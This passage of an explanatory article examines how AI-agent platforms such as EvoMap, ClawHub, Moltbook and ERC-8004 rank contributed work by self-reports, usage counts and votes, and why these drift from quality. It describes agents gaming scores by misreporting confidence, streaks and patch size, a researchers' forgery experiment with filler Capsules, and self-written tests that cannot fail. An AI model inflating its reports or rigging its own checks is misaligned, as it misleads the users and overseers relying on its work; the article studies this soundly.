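# Self-reported metrics, usage counts and votes as quality signals for content contributed by AI agents

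## What agent platforms collect and how they rank

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as editing code or booking a flight, with little human input. By early 2026, several platforms let agents publish work for other agents to use. Each piece of work, called a contribution, may be a bug fix, a set of instructions, a forum post or a paid service. Contributions arrive too fast for human editors to review, so the platforms rank them by numbers that software can collect: what contributors report about their own success, how often other agents use a contribution, and how other agents vote on it. A quality signal is a number that a platform treats as evidence that a contribution is good.

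### Why agents share work

A deployed language model doesn't retain what it learns on a job. If an agent solves a stubborn error, the solution is lost when the session ends unless the agent or its operator (the person or organisation that runs it) writes it down. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, describes agents working out the same strategy again in every new context window (the text a model can take in at once). The usual remedy is to store the procedure outside the model, as code or written instructions, where a later session can find it.

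That helps one agent, but other people's agents still start from nothing. Philo complains about this in *A global "Memory Bank" for our AI Agents to share bug fixes*. A coding assistant finally fixes a strange bug, and the next day another person's assistant gets stuck on the same one. Philo's small project, Agentic Commons, has agents post their fixes automatically and search for other agents' fixes when they hit an error.

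In his letter *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*, Andrew Ng asks whether coding agents should have their own version of Stack Overflow, the site where human programmers ask questions, answer them and vote on the answers. His own, more modest project, Context Hub, gives agents up-to-date API documentation and lets them report bugs and gaps, which human maintainers can then fix. Its collection grew from under 100 documents to almost 1,000 in about a week.

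A reply to Philo's announcement raised the concern that agents free to submit any solution could submit malicious ones. Useless submissions are probably much more common. The platform needs a way to sort submissions in either case.

### Four kinds of platform

EvoMap is a shared library of solutions. Agents upload solutions to a central server, the Hub, and other agents search it when their own stored solutions fail. In *Behind EvoMap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected data from 11 February to 30 March 2026 and found about 1.6 million items and 128,054 agents. Nearly all the items are either "Genes", which give general guidance for a class of problem, or "Capsules", which hold a concrete solution to one case.

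ClawHub is a registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent installs to do a kind of task. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 33,399 listings in March, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. The rate of new listings peaked in March and fell to a fraction of that by May. As of late November 2026, OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* still described the registry as open to publishers, with automated checks, user reports and moderators. ClawHub is well known, but SkillsMP, which indexes public skill files from the code-hosting site GitHub, is far larger. It listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June, according to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026).

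Moltbook, which Meta bought in 2026, is a Reddit-style forum where every participant is an agent. After an operator installs a Moltbook skill, the agent fetches an instruction file every 30 minutes and follows it to check the feed, and it may comment or post. Agents vote on each other's posts and comments, and accumulate a reputation score called karma. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.3 million posts, 6.7 million comments and more than 120,000 agents between 27 January and 9 March 2026.

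ERC-8004 is a standard that defines public registries of AI agents for hire. The registries are kept on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single company controls), so that agents from different organisations can look each other up before doing business. One registry holds identities, another holds ratings from clients, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work. The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and reached two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, within days. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 13 May there were more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 feedback records. Only 3 per cent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file and a working address, so a client could contact only roughly 12,000 of them. The registry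 for independent checks had no confirmed deployment on any of the three chains at that date.

### One fix, from publication to reuse

Suppose an agent looks after a web shop whose program keeps crashing because its calls to a payment service time out. On EvoMap, which has the most elaborate procedure of the four platforms, the agent first searches its own stored solutions and then sends the same query to the Hub. Neither search finds a match, so the agent replaces the call that blocks the program with one that runs in the background.

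The agent then writes up the result. The Gene specifies when the guidance applies (such as after a timeout error), what the agent must leave alone (such as the project's version history) and which test has to pass. The Capsule contains the patch, the error trace that should bring it up in a search, and a record of its performance. The agent runs the test on its own machine and, if the test fails, undoes the change. If the test passes, the agent saves the Capsule and, if sharing is on, uploads the bundle.

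The Hub checks the upload for duplicates. According to EvoMap's *Evolution Mechanism*, it rejects a bundle whose similarity to another author's item reaches 0.95, and applies a stricter limit of 0.80 to an author's own earlier items. What survives becomes a candidate, which other agents cannot yet see. Promotion is the step that makes it visible, and it depends on a combined score that the Hub recomputes every hour, the GDI:

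GDI = 0.35 × intrinsic + 0.30 × usage + 0.20 × social + 0.15 × freshness

The intrinsic part comes mostly from fields that the author fills in at publication. The usage part covers fetches by other agents and successful runs. The social part covers votes, reviews, and some checks of validation and completeness. Freshness halves about every 62 days after the last activity. The fix needs a score of at least 25 out of 100. It also needs an intrinsic score of at least 0.4 out of 1, a stated confidence of at least 0.5, at least one success, and a publisher with a reputation of at least 30. It can't have a majority of failed validations.

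Other agents cannot see a candidate at this gate, so they cannot fetch it or vote on it, and the half of the formula that covers usage and social standing has almost no data. The fix can still pass. On the published weights, full marks for freshness give 15 points and the minimum intrinsic score gives 14, for a total of 29 before any other agent has interacted with it. At this stage, the fix passes on the basis of its author's description. Ye and colleagues found that 75 per cent of items were promoted.

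Some weeks later, an agent at another company hits the same timeout. It queries the Hub, which looks for items with a similar function, and downloads the Capsule. EvoMap records the download as a call. If the patch then solves the second agent's problem, EvoMap also records a reuse. The author earns credits, the platform's currency, and the usage part of the score rises. Upvotes and downvotes move the fix up or down in later searches. EvoMap is meant to work this way, but Ye and colleagues found that no agent had ever called 98 per cent of the items.

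Publishing the same fix on ClawHub would be simpler. The publisher needs a GitHub account at least a week old, as OpenClaw's *ClawHub* stated in May 2026, and the skill goes through automated security scans, but it does not have to reach a quality score before users can find it. ClawHub ranks skills at search time, and OpenClaw's *HTTP API* describes an order based mainly on how well a listing's text matches the query, with a small bonus for popularity. That bonus is logarithmic and capped, so a rise from 100 to 1,000 downloads adds about as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and beyond some point further downloads add nothing. A separate "trending" list ranks skills only by installs over the past seven days.

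On Moltbook, the agent would describe its fix in a post and collect votes. Under ERC-8004, it would offer itself as a repair service, and each client could leave a numerical score and tag it with what it measures, such as uptime or success rate. The registry stores these scores and rejects any from the agent's owner or operators. Whoever reads the scores decides how to turn them into a ranking.

### Three families of signal

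All these numbers are proxies for whether a contribution works and helps, which is hard to measure directly. They fall into three groups that differ mainly in where the number comes from.

| Family | Examples | Who produces the number | Who can check it | What it costs to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported metric | Confidence, run of successes, lines changed (EvoMap) | The contributor | Nobody, short of running the contribution again | Filling in a field |
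| Usage count | Fetches (EvoMap), downloads and installs (ClawHub) | The platform's server or the user's own software | The platform, from its records; outsiders see only a total | One request or install per count |
| Peer vote | Upvotes (Moltbook), stars (ClawHub), client ratings (ERC-8004) | Other accounts | Anyone can see a public rating, but rarely whether the voter tried the item | One request; on ERC-8004, a small transaction fee |

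A self-reported metric is a value that the contributor supplies and nobody else checks. Examples are the shop agent's confidence in its patch and the number of lines it claims to have changed. The agent enters the line count on the Hub itself, even though the number seems like a hard fact.

Usage counts look more objective because they normally depend on someone other than the author. What they count varies widely. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, ClawHub's install counts come from the user's own software, which reports the skills it finds when a logged-in user runs a particular synchronisation command. Users can switch this reporting off. The count shows how many distinct users have a skill but uses no logs of what happened when they ran it, so a skill that failed the first time still counts as installed. Xiong and Zhang left install counts out of their analysis because the reporting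 misses too many installs.

A peer vote is an upvote, downvote, rating or review from another agent. It is attractive because it is the only one of the three signals that expresses somebody else's judgement. But votes are very cheap, even on ERC-8004, where each rating is a blockchain transaction with a fee. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating a reputation there at about five and a half cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two chains.

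The families of signals are not interchangeable, even when platforms use the same word for them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a security study of 6,309 skills, analysed popularity separately on its two marketplaces because SkillsMP shows stars, which are a kind of vote, and ClawHub shows downloads. Heavy use also does not show that a skill is valuable. Li cites a benchmark in which agents used skills at high rates but benefited little from them.

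### The case for cheap signals

Platforms have practical reasons to rank content by these numbers. A self-report is available as soon as a fix is published, when no other record of it exists. Downloads and votes accumulate without paid staff. None of these signals requires a person who understands payment services.

The alternative is to test every contribution, and the computing power needed depends heavily on the test. Ye and colleagues' data imply that agents were adding roughly 19,000 Capsules a day to EvoMap in March 2026. Testing each one for a minute would keep about fourteen machines busy around the clock, which is affordable. If each test took half an hour, because an agent had to rebuild a whole project and run it, the platform would need about four hundred machines.

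Computing time may not be the biggest obstacle to testing. A fair test of the timeout fix needs the same version of the same software, and a payment service that is slow at the right moment. For many contributions, such as a skill for drafting marketing copy, nobody could specify the correct result in advance. Human experts can judge these, but slowly. Xiong and Zhang had two annotators, with seven and five years of experience, label 180 ClawHub skills, about one in 360 of those in the registry, for security concerns alone. The two had to talk through their disagreements before the labels were usable.

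EvoMap also argues that the signals correct each other. If the initial score undervalues a good Capsule, wide reuse will lift it, and votes will catch a bad one that the initial score missed. This argument is reasonable where the later signals exist and come from independent parties, but often they do not exist. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86 per cent of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment.

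### Honest error, inflation and collusion

A misleading number can be an honest error. The shop agent may report a confidence of 0.95 because its test passed, when the payment service had actually recovered by itself while the agent was editing. Later users may make the same mistake and upvote the fix because their own trouble happened to end when they tried it.

A single operator can deliberately inflate its metrics by entering a higher confidence than the agent had, or by having the agent repeatedly download its own fix. The operator can also run many accounts that appear to belong to different people, known as Sybil identities, so that the platform counts one party as many. Collusion requires at least two separate parties who agree to rate or use each other's contributions for mutual gain.

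Inaccurate reports, downloads inflated by a single operator, and collusion can look alike on the public page, where each may show a confident description, forty downloads and six upvotes. They need different remedies. Rerunning the fix on another machine will expose many honest errors, as well as false reports of success, whatever the motive. To detect that all forty downloads came from one operator, the platform has to find out who controls the accounts. Knowing every account's owner would still not settle a case of collusion, because two operators who trade upvotes are separate parties, and each may actually have tried the other's fix.

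## Why a measure drifts from quality once rank depends on it

A number can track quality well while nobody has a reason to change it, but ranking by that number gives everybody a reason. On EvoMap, a higher score brings promotion, credits and more fetches, and on an ERC-8004 registry, good ratings bring paying clients. In the 1970s, an economist and a psychologist warned that numbers used this way tend to become less reliable, and later work in statistics and game theory has made their warnings precise enough to use in calculations.

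### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, stated his law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This happens in banking because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, so money can move out of whatever category the authorities are trying to control (McIntyre 2000).

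*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that a pattern may be real and still depend on the institutions that existed when someone collected the data. A platform might correctly find that fixes with long descriptions work better, but that pattern could disappear within weeks of the platform rewarding long descriptions. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, restated the law in its better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

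The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes. He argued that the more heavily officials rely on a social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" behind it. In one of his examples, an experiment in Texarkana, contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to the pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, so the scores stopped showing what the pupils had learned, and the teaching got worse.

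Both kinds of damage can happen on an agent platform. A false line count makes EvoMap's score less informative. An agent that polishes the description of a fix instead of trying the fix on another version of the software does worse work because of the score.

### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and the goal it stands for: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

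The regressional variant requires no bad behaviour, because anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone, when the tallest candidates are usually not the best players. On an agent platform, the top of the list accumulates fixes that passed their tests by luck, such as a timeout patch tested just as the payment service recovered.

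In the extremal variant, a measure tracks quality in ordinary cases but not at the extreme. EvoMap gives a higher score to fixes that change fewer files and lines, to encourage careful, targeted edits. Among ordinary fixes, a patch of twenty lines may well be more careful than one of three hundred. But the smallest change that makes an error disappear is sometimes a single line that hides the error message, and a platform that strongly rewards small changes will receive more fixes of this kind.

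The causal variant occurs when the platform itself changes the proxy without changing quality. EvoMap also scores the length of an item's summary. Authors who understand a problem may write both better fixes and fuller summaries, in which case length correlates with quality. If the Hub had its upload tool expand every summary to 200 characters, the summaries would grow but the fixes would stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies what happens when developers optimise language models against an imperfect automatic judge, describes the same problem with answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so the judge may learn to favour length, and the models then produce longer answers that are no better.

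In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims exploits the measure. EvoMap pays credits on promotion, before any other agent has used the item. An operator can therefore earn credits by publishing in bulk and by doing anything that raises the score, and Ye and colleagues confirmed by experiment that invented figures raise it. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when the regulator's own reward creates the problem. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

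These mechanisms often occur together, but some are easier for a platform to correct than others. *Embedded Agency* describes the regressional variant as the easiest to correct, because a platform can use ordinary probability theory to work out how far to discount a high score. The adversarial variant is much harder to correct, as two calculations show.

### How much of a lead is noise

Let Q be the true quality of a contribution and P its score. The score equals quality plus an error e:

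P = Q + e

Suppose Q and e are independent and each is normally distributed (a bell curve) with a mean of zero, so zero represents the average contribution. The variance of a quantity, written var, measures how widely its values spread.

For normal quantities with zero means, the best estimate of Q from P is P multiplied by a constant, and that constant is the covariance of Q and P divided by the variance of P. The covariance measures how far the two move together. Since P contains Q, and e is unrelated to Q, the covariance of Q and P is just var(Q). The variance of P is var(Q) + var(e). So

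expected Q given P = P × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(e))

If quality and noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half. Symmetry gives the same answer when Q and e have the same distribution, because each then accounts for half of the total on average. A fix that scores 3 points above average is probably 1.5 points better than average. If one fix leads another by a point, half of that lead is noise. If noise has three times the variance of quality, three quarters of the lead is noise.

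Discounting scores for noise can change their order, but only if some scores are noisier than others, because otherwise every score shrinks by the same fraction. Suppose var(Q) = 1. A new fix scores 2.0 after a handful of runs, with a noise variance of 3, and an older fix scores 1.0 after hundreds of runs, with a noise variance of 0.25. The older fix has the higher expected quality, at 1.0 × 1/1.25 = 0.8, compared with 2.0 × 1/4 = 0.5 for the new one.

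Noise also distorts rankings more among the top items than across the whole list. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proved that when quality and noise are normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality among items above a cut-off falls towards zero as the cut-off rises, even when their expected quality keeps rising. If quality and noise have equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 across all items but only about 0.35 among the top 5 per cent. Such a score can therefore produce a decent shortlist but is a poor guide to which item on it is best.

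### What fifty fakes do to a list of a thousand

With cheating added to the example, 950 of 1,000 contributions are honest and 50 are fake. The honest contributions' quality and noise each follow a standard normal distribution (mean zero, variance one). Each fake has a quality of −1, which is clearly below average, but its publisher has boosted its score by 3 points. The fakes' scores also contain standard normal noise. The platform shows users the 50 items with the highest scores.

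An honest item's score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 1.41. A fake's score has a mean of −1 + 3 = 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The cut-off that lets in 50 items is about 2.53:

- For an honest item, this is 2.53 / 1.41 = 1.79 standard deviations above the mean. About 3.7 per cent of honest items exceed it, and 3.7 per cent of 950 is 35.
- For a fake, it is only 2.53 − 2 = 0.53 standard deviations above the mean. About 30 per cent of fakes exceed it, and 30 per cent of 50 is 15.

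Fakes make up 5 per cent of the supply but 30 per cent of the top 50. A fake is about eight times as likely as an honest item to get in, although its quality is one point below the honest average. The average quality of the top 50 is 0.8, compared with 1.4 if only the honest items were ranked.

The discount from the previous calculation doesn't help here. If the platform halves every score, it estimates the quality of a fake that scores 3 as 1.5, when its true quality is −1. The formula works only if errors fall on good and bad items alike, but cheats introduce errors where they gain most.

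### When faking pays

How big a boost someone can get by cheating depends on the effort or expense involved. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates. Contestant reads the rule and may alter his features before Jury applies it, but altering them reduces his payoff. Jury wants its decisions to match what Contestant's original features deserved, while Contestant wants the highest payoff. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so a rejected Contestant gains 2 by getting in. He makes a change only if he can get accepted with a reduction of less than 2.

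Their opening example is school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school selects on it, parents can fill the attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and any family will buy up to 60 books to secure a place. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family that started with 40 or more gets in. If it sets the bar at 160, only families that started with 100 or more can reach it, so the school admits the families it wanted. But those families may have to buy up to 60 useless books too.

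Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of costs like this one, but that for costs in general, even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable to find. On data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even with only a small amount of gaming.

Raising the threshold works in the school example because every extra book costs money. On EvoMap, a stated confidence of 0.99 is as easy to enter as one of 0.50, so dishonest authors can reach any threshold that honest ones can. On ERC-8004, where a fabricated reputation costs a few cents, faking one is profitable whenever it attracts work worth more than that. In general, a signal stays useful only if the effort or expense of faking it exceeds the gain. Keeping the rule secret is a weak substitute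 because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) provides good evidence of what happens when a signal suddenly takes less effort to produce. It studies Freelancer.com, a site where workers apply for short-term jobs with a price and a written proposal. Tailoring a proposal to the job used to take effort, so it signalled something about the worker. Before language models spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a programmer's chance of being hired as much as a $26 cut in price. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would complete the job. In a simulated market where proposals reveal nothing, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 per cent less often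 than before, and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool on the same site that writes a tailored cover letter with one click. After its launch in April 2023, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52 per cent, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22 per cent. Employers seem to have shifted to reputation scores because they were harder to fake, which may have made it harder for newcomers to get work. Agent platforms have had the same problem with descriptions from the start, because every contributor can generate a polished one with almost no effort.

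### Gaming and real improvement

An agent can respond to a published rule by improving its work or by gaming the rule. Since EvoMap rewards small changes, one agent may rewrite its patch to touch two files instead of six, while another may leave its patch alone and report a smaller number. Both scores go up, but only the rewritten patch is better for the next user.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) models an evaluator who chooses a rule based on certain features and a person being evaluated who decides where to put effort to raise them. Some of that effort is self-improvement and some is gaming, and the paper works out exactly when a rule can encourage the effort the evaluator wants. EvoMap's rule is poorly suited to this for patch size, because contributors report the size themselves. They earn the same reward for misreporting the size as for rewriting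 the patch, and misreporting is less work.

In a later model, from *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people choose between manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, and improvement, which is reliable but takes a lot of effort. Those just short of the threshold tend to risk manipulation because they need only a small push. If improvement takes too much effort, everyone who acts at all manipulates. Moving the threshold changes who is tempted to manipulate, but the overall pattern depends on the relative effort and effectiveness of the two options. If agents behave the same way, EvoMap wouldn't get better fixes just by raising its promotion score from 25 to 35. It would have to make honest testing easier or false reports more likely to fail.

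### What people click and what they say they want

A usage count can stop reflecting value even when nobody fakes anything. The best evidence comes from social media, where recommender systems rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent looking. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gives people what they say they want. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to be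 shown similar tweets.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, which was the measure the company was optimising.

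The comparison with the followed accounts makes this study stronger than earlier ones, which could not rule out that people saw angry posts because they followed angry accounts. But the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the researchers looked at each user's feed only once. Asking people what they want isn't a perfect measure either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because users saw less from the other political side.

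A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It compared the personal values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from among these ran slightly against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. Replies may be part of the reason, because people often reply to posts they disagree with, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly.

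Agents don't scroll through feeds angrily, so we can't infer much about EvoMap or ClawHub from the size of these effects. But the same underlying problem applies there, because a fetch, like a reply, shows only that something drew a response.

### When an imperfect ranking still helps

One objection is that a flawed ranking is still better than none. An agent can't try 1.6 million items at random, and users rated even Twitter's algorithm slightly higher than a plain list of recent posts. In the normal model, too, a higher score always means higher expected quality, as long as the noise is independent of quality. If the noise has nine times the variance of quality, a one-point lead in score still means a lead of a tenth of a point in expected quality.

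The example of the thousand contributions shows how far this protection extends once there are cheats. An item picked at random from the whole pool has an expected quality of −0.05. The table gives the expected results of ranking for boosts of different sizes, with all else unchanged.

| Boost to each fake | Fakes in top 50 | Average quality of top 50 | Fakes in top 10 | Average quality of top 10 |
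|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes in the pool | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 3 points | 15 | 0.8 | 3 or 4 | 0.9 |
| 4 points | 28 | 0.2 | 8 | −0.3 |
| 5 points | 39 | −0.4 | Nearly all | −0.9 |

With a boost of 3, the ranking is damaged but still well worth having. With a boost of 5, users would do better to pick at random. With a boost of 4, the top 50 is still slightly better than a random choice, but the top 10 is worse. Tighter selection normally improves a list, but here it concentrates the fakes. An agent that always takes the first search result is selecting very tightly, so it is exposed to this problem.

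A platform's row in the table depends on how hard its measure is to fake. If each extra point takes money or time, most cheats will stop at a modest boost and the ranking will keep some of its value. A cheat who can type in any number isn't limited to a boost of 3. The number of fakes would not stay at 50 for long either, since a method that works for one account can work for thousands.

A ranking can fail even when nobody cheats, if its errors are occasionally very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) compares normal noise with noise that follows a power law, in which extreme values are far more common. If the noise has a thicker tail than quality does, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores. In a simple example, 1,000 honest items have standard normal quality and noise, and a counting error adds 20 points to ten of them at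 random. Those ten take the first ten places with an average quality of zero, while the next forty average about 1.5.

Usage counts are more likely than self-reported metrics or votes to drift from quality once rank depends on them, because an item's popularity can bring it more use. On EvoMap, hardly any items were ever called, but those that were averaged hundreds of calls each. ClawHub's cap on its download bonus is a sensible precaution against this effect.

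## Self-reported success and self-written tests

An agent that publishes a fix on EvoMap supplies most of the numbers behind the fix's first score and writes the test the fix has to pass. The Hub doesn't monitor the work. Whether these reports can separate good fixes from bad ones depends on what the agent gains by being believed and how well it can judge its own work.

### Cheap talk

Economists use the term cheap talk for a message that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models it as a game between a Sender, who has private information, and a Receiver, who acts on what the Sender reports. When their interests differ, the Sender in equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing strategy alone) reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The closer the two sides' preferences,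 the more the message can convey.

Suppose the quality of a fix is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The Hub aims to rank each fix at its quality, but every author wants a rank 0.1 higher. An exact scale fails because authors add 0.1 to their reports, the Hub starts subtracting it, and authors then add more. Two labels can still work. Authors whose fix has a quality below 0.3 say "ordinary" and the rest say "good", and the Hub ranks each fix at the average quality of its group, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An author whose fix is at exactly 0.3 wants a rank of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either label. Every other author prefers the honest label. Three labels would work only if authors wanted less than about 0.083 extra. If they wanted 0.25 or more, no label would convey anything.

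According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on cheap talk, a sender can reveal everything if it wants the same thing as the receiver, but its messages carry no information if their interests are directly opposed. An operator who publishes for credits is close to the second case, because it wants a high rank whatever the quality of its fix. If any report earned a higher rank, every such operator would send it. A company whose own agents share fixes with each other is close to the first case, so it has much more reason to trust their reports.

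*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie at the other. A platform can move away from cheap talk by penalizing false reports, which EvoMap tries to do through the publisher's reputation.

### The intrinsic score

The intrinsic part of EvoMap's score is the mean of six terms, each scaled from 0 to 1. The table applies the formula, as Ye and colleagues describe it, to the web shop's timeout fix, with plausible values for a new publisher.

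| Term | How EvoMap scales it | The shop agent's entry | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | As stated | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Success streak | Runs without a failure ÷ 10, at most 1 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Size of change | 1 − (files × lines ÷ 1,000), at least 0 | 2 files, 30 lines | 0.94 |
| Trigger count | Conditions listed ÷ 5, at most 1 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Summary length | Characters ÷ 200, at most 1 | 140 | 0.70 |
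| Reputation | Publisher's reputation ÷ 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

The values add up to 3.94, so the intrinsic score is 3.94 / 6 = 0.66. Without changing the patch, the agent could raise this score to 0.91 by reporting a confidence of 0.99, a streak of 10 and a change of five lines in one file, listing five triggers, and padding the summary to 200 characters.

Ye and colleagues count every term except reputation as self-reported. Confidence, streak and size describe events on the author's machine, which the Hub can't observe. The Hub could count the triggers and the summary's characters itself, so an author can't lie about those but can easily pad them. EvoMap calls these two terms "trigger specificity" and "summary quality", although the formula only counts triggers and characters.

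Self-reports can indirectly raise an author's reputation, even though the author can't enter it and it is the one term meant to be independent of them. According to EvoMap's *Reputation System*, a new account starts at 50. It can gain up to 25 points for the share of its items that win promotion, up to 13 for their average overall score, and up to 12 for stated confidence, which counts only for items that other agents have fetched and reused. That condition is sensible because it ties a claim to some later use. The other two components are weaker because they don't require any use. A publisher with 30 items, all promoted, with an average score of 40 and no rejections or penalties, has a reputation of 50 + 25 + 5 = 80 even if nobody has ever fetched any of them. Promotion depends heavily on self-reports at that stage.

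### The forgery experiment

Ye and colleagues tested how much metadata alone could achieve. They registered new accounts and published Capsules that contained abstracts of research papers instead of working solutions. A language model paraphrased the abstracts to produce summaries and triggers, so the items differed in wording but not in usefulness. The researchers then varied the five fields that an author controls and ran each setting 30 times. They marked every item as a test because EvoMap doesn't let publishers delete uploads.

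The percentiles below compare each setting's average overall score with those of Capsules that EvoMap had already promoted.

| Setting | Overall score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Worst values in all five fields | 23.9 | 1.6 |
| "Median" values | 38.6 | 65.0 |
| Best values in all five fields | 40.2 | 75.3 |
| Best, except a large change (8 files, 300 lines) | 36.0 | 51.8 |
| Best, except a single trigger | 36.8 | 56.5 |
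| Best, except a 50-character summary | 37.2 | 58.6 |
| Best, except a streak of zero | 37.5 | 60.4 |
| Best, except a confidence of 0.10 | 37.8 | 61.5 |

Filler with good metadata outranked three quarters of the promoted Capsules, and filler with typical metadata outranked almost two thirds. The score clearly did not depend on whether an item contained a solution. These percentiles are probably somewhat inflated, because new uploads get full marks for freshness. Under EvoMap's published weights, an item loses about 4 points after a month without activity, as much as the largest effect of any single field.

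Size of change had the most influence of the five fields, and the Hub cannot confirm it because authors do not have to upload their full edit history.

The best values gained only 1.6 points over the "median" ones because typical reports were already near the top of the scale. In the median setting, a change of 2 files and 30 lines earned 0.94 out of 1, and the streak was over the limit of 10. High typical values make it hard for an excellent fix to stand out, but they don't prove that authors were lying.

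The label "median" is misleading for the streak field. The median setting used a streak of 323, but in a separate part of the experiment the researchers gave the middle value among published items as 4. The 323 may be an average raised by a few very long streaks. When they used a streak of 4 and left the other median values unchanged, the score was 35.4, at the 47th percentile. A publisher with an ordinary streak could therefore gain nearly 5 points from the best metadata, about three times what the headline comparison suggests.

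The experiment shows that forgery would work, but it doesn't measure how often it happens. Only six promoted Capsules fully matched the best setting. They averaged 3 calls each, which is more than 99 per cent of items received, but six is too few to draw conclusions from. A real one-line fix with a careful write-up would also match the setting, so these six may not be forged.

### Why new accounts scored less than the formula predicts

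The intrinsic scores that the Hub gave the forgeries don't match the published formula. One likely reason is that EvoMap discounts self-reported values. It accepts them in full from publishers with a reputation of at least 70, but multiplies them by 0.65 at the starting reputation of 50 and by 0.3 at 30 or below. The next table applies the 0.65 multiplier to all five fields.

| Setting | Published formula | Formula with the discount | Observed |
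|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| "Median" | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Best | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The discount brings the best setting close to the observed value but overshoots for the other two. Changing the confidence or the streak alone moved the intrinsic score by slightly under half of what the formula predicts, while changing the size, triggers or summary alone moved it by about 70 to 74 per cent of the prediction. This is roughly what would happen if the Hub applied the discount only to confidence and streak, and something else shrank every term. The published formula doesn't explain this additional shrinkage.

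Either way, the discount reduces an honest newcomer's reports by the same fraction as a forger's, so it can't distinguish the two. If the discount doesn't apply to size, it also fails to reduce an uncheckable claim that already has the most influence.

### Tests that cannot fail

EvoMap's second safeguard is a test that a Capsule must pass on the author's machine before the agent saves it. The test is a list of validation commands in the Gene. The Gene's author writes these commands, so Ye and colleagues checked how many could catch a failure.

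They first used text patterns, which they built after reading 1,000 validation commands by hand. A command counted as trivial if it would succeed whatever the solution did, for example by printing a word such as "passed" or checking which version of a program was installed. They labelled a Gene trivial only if all its commands were. The patterns were deliberately narrow, so this step gives a minimum figure.

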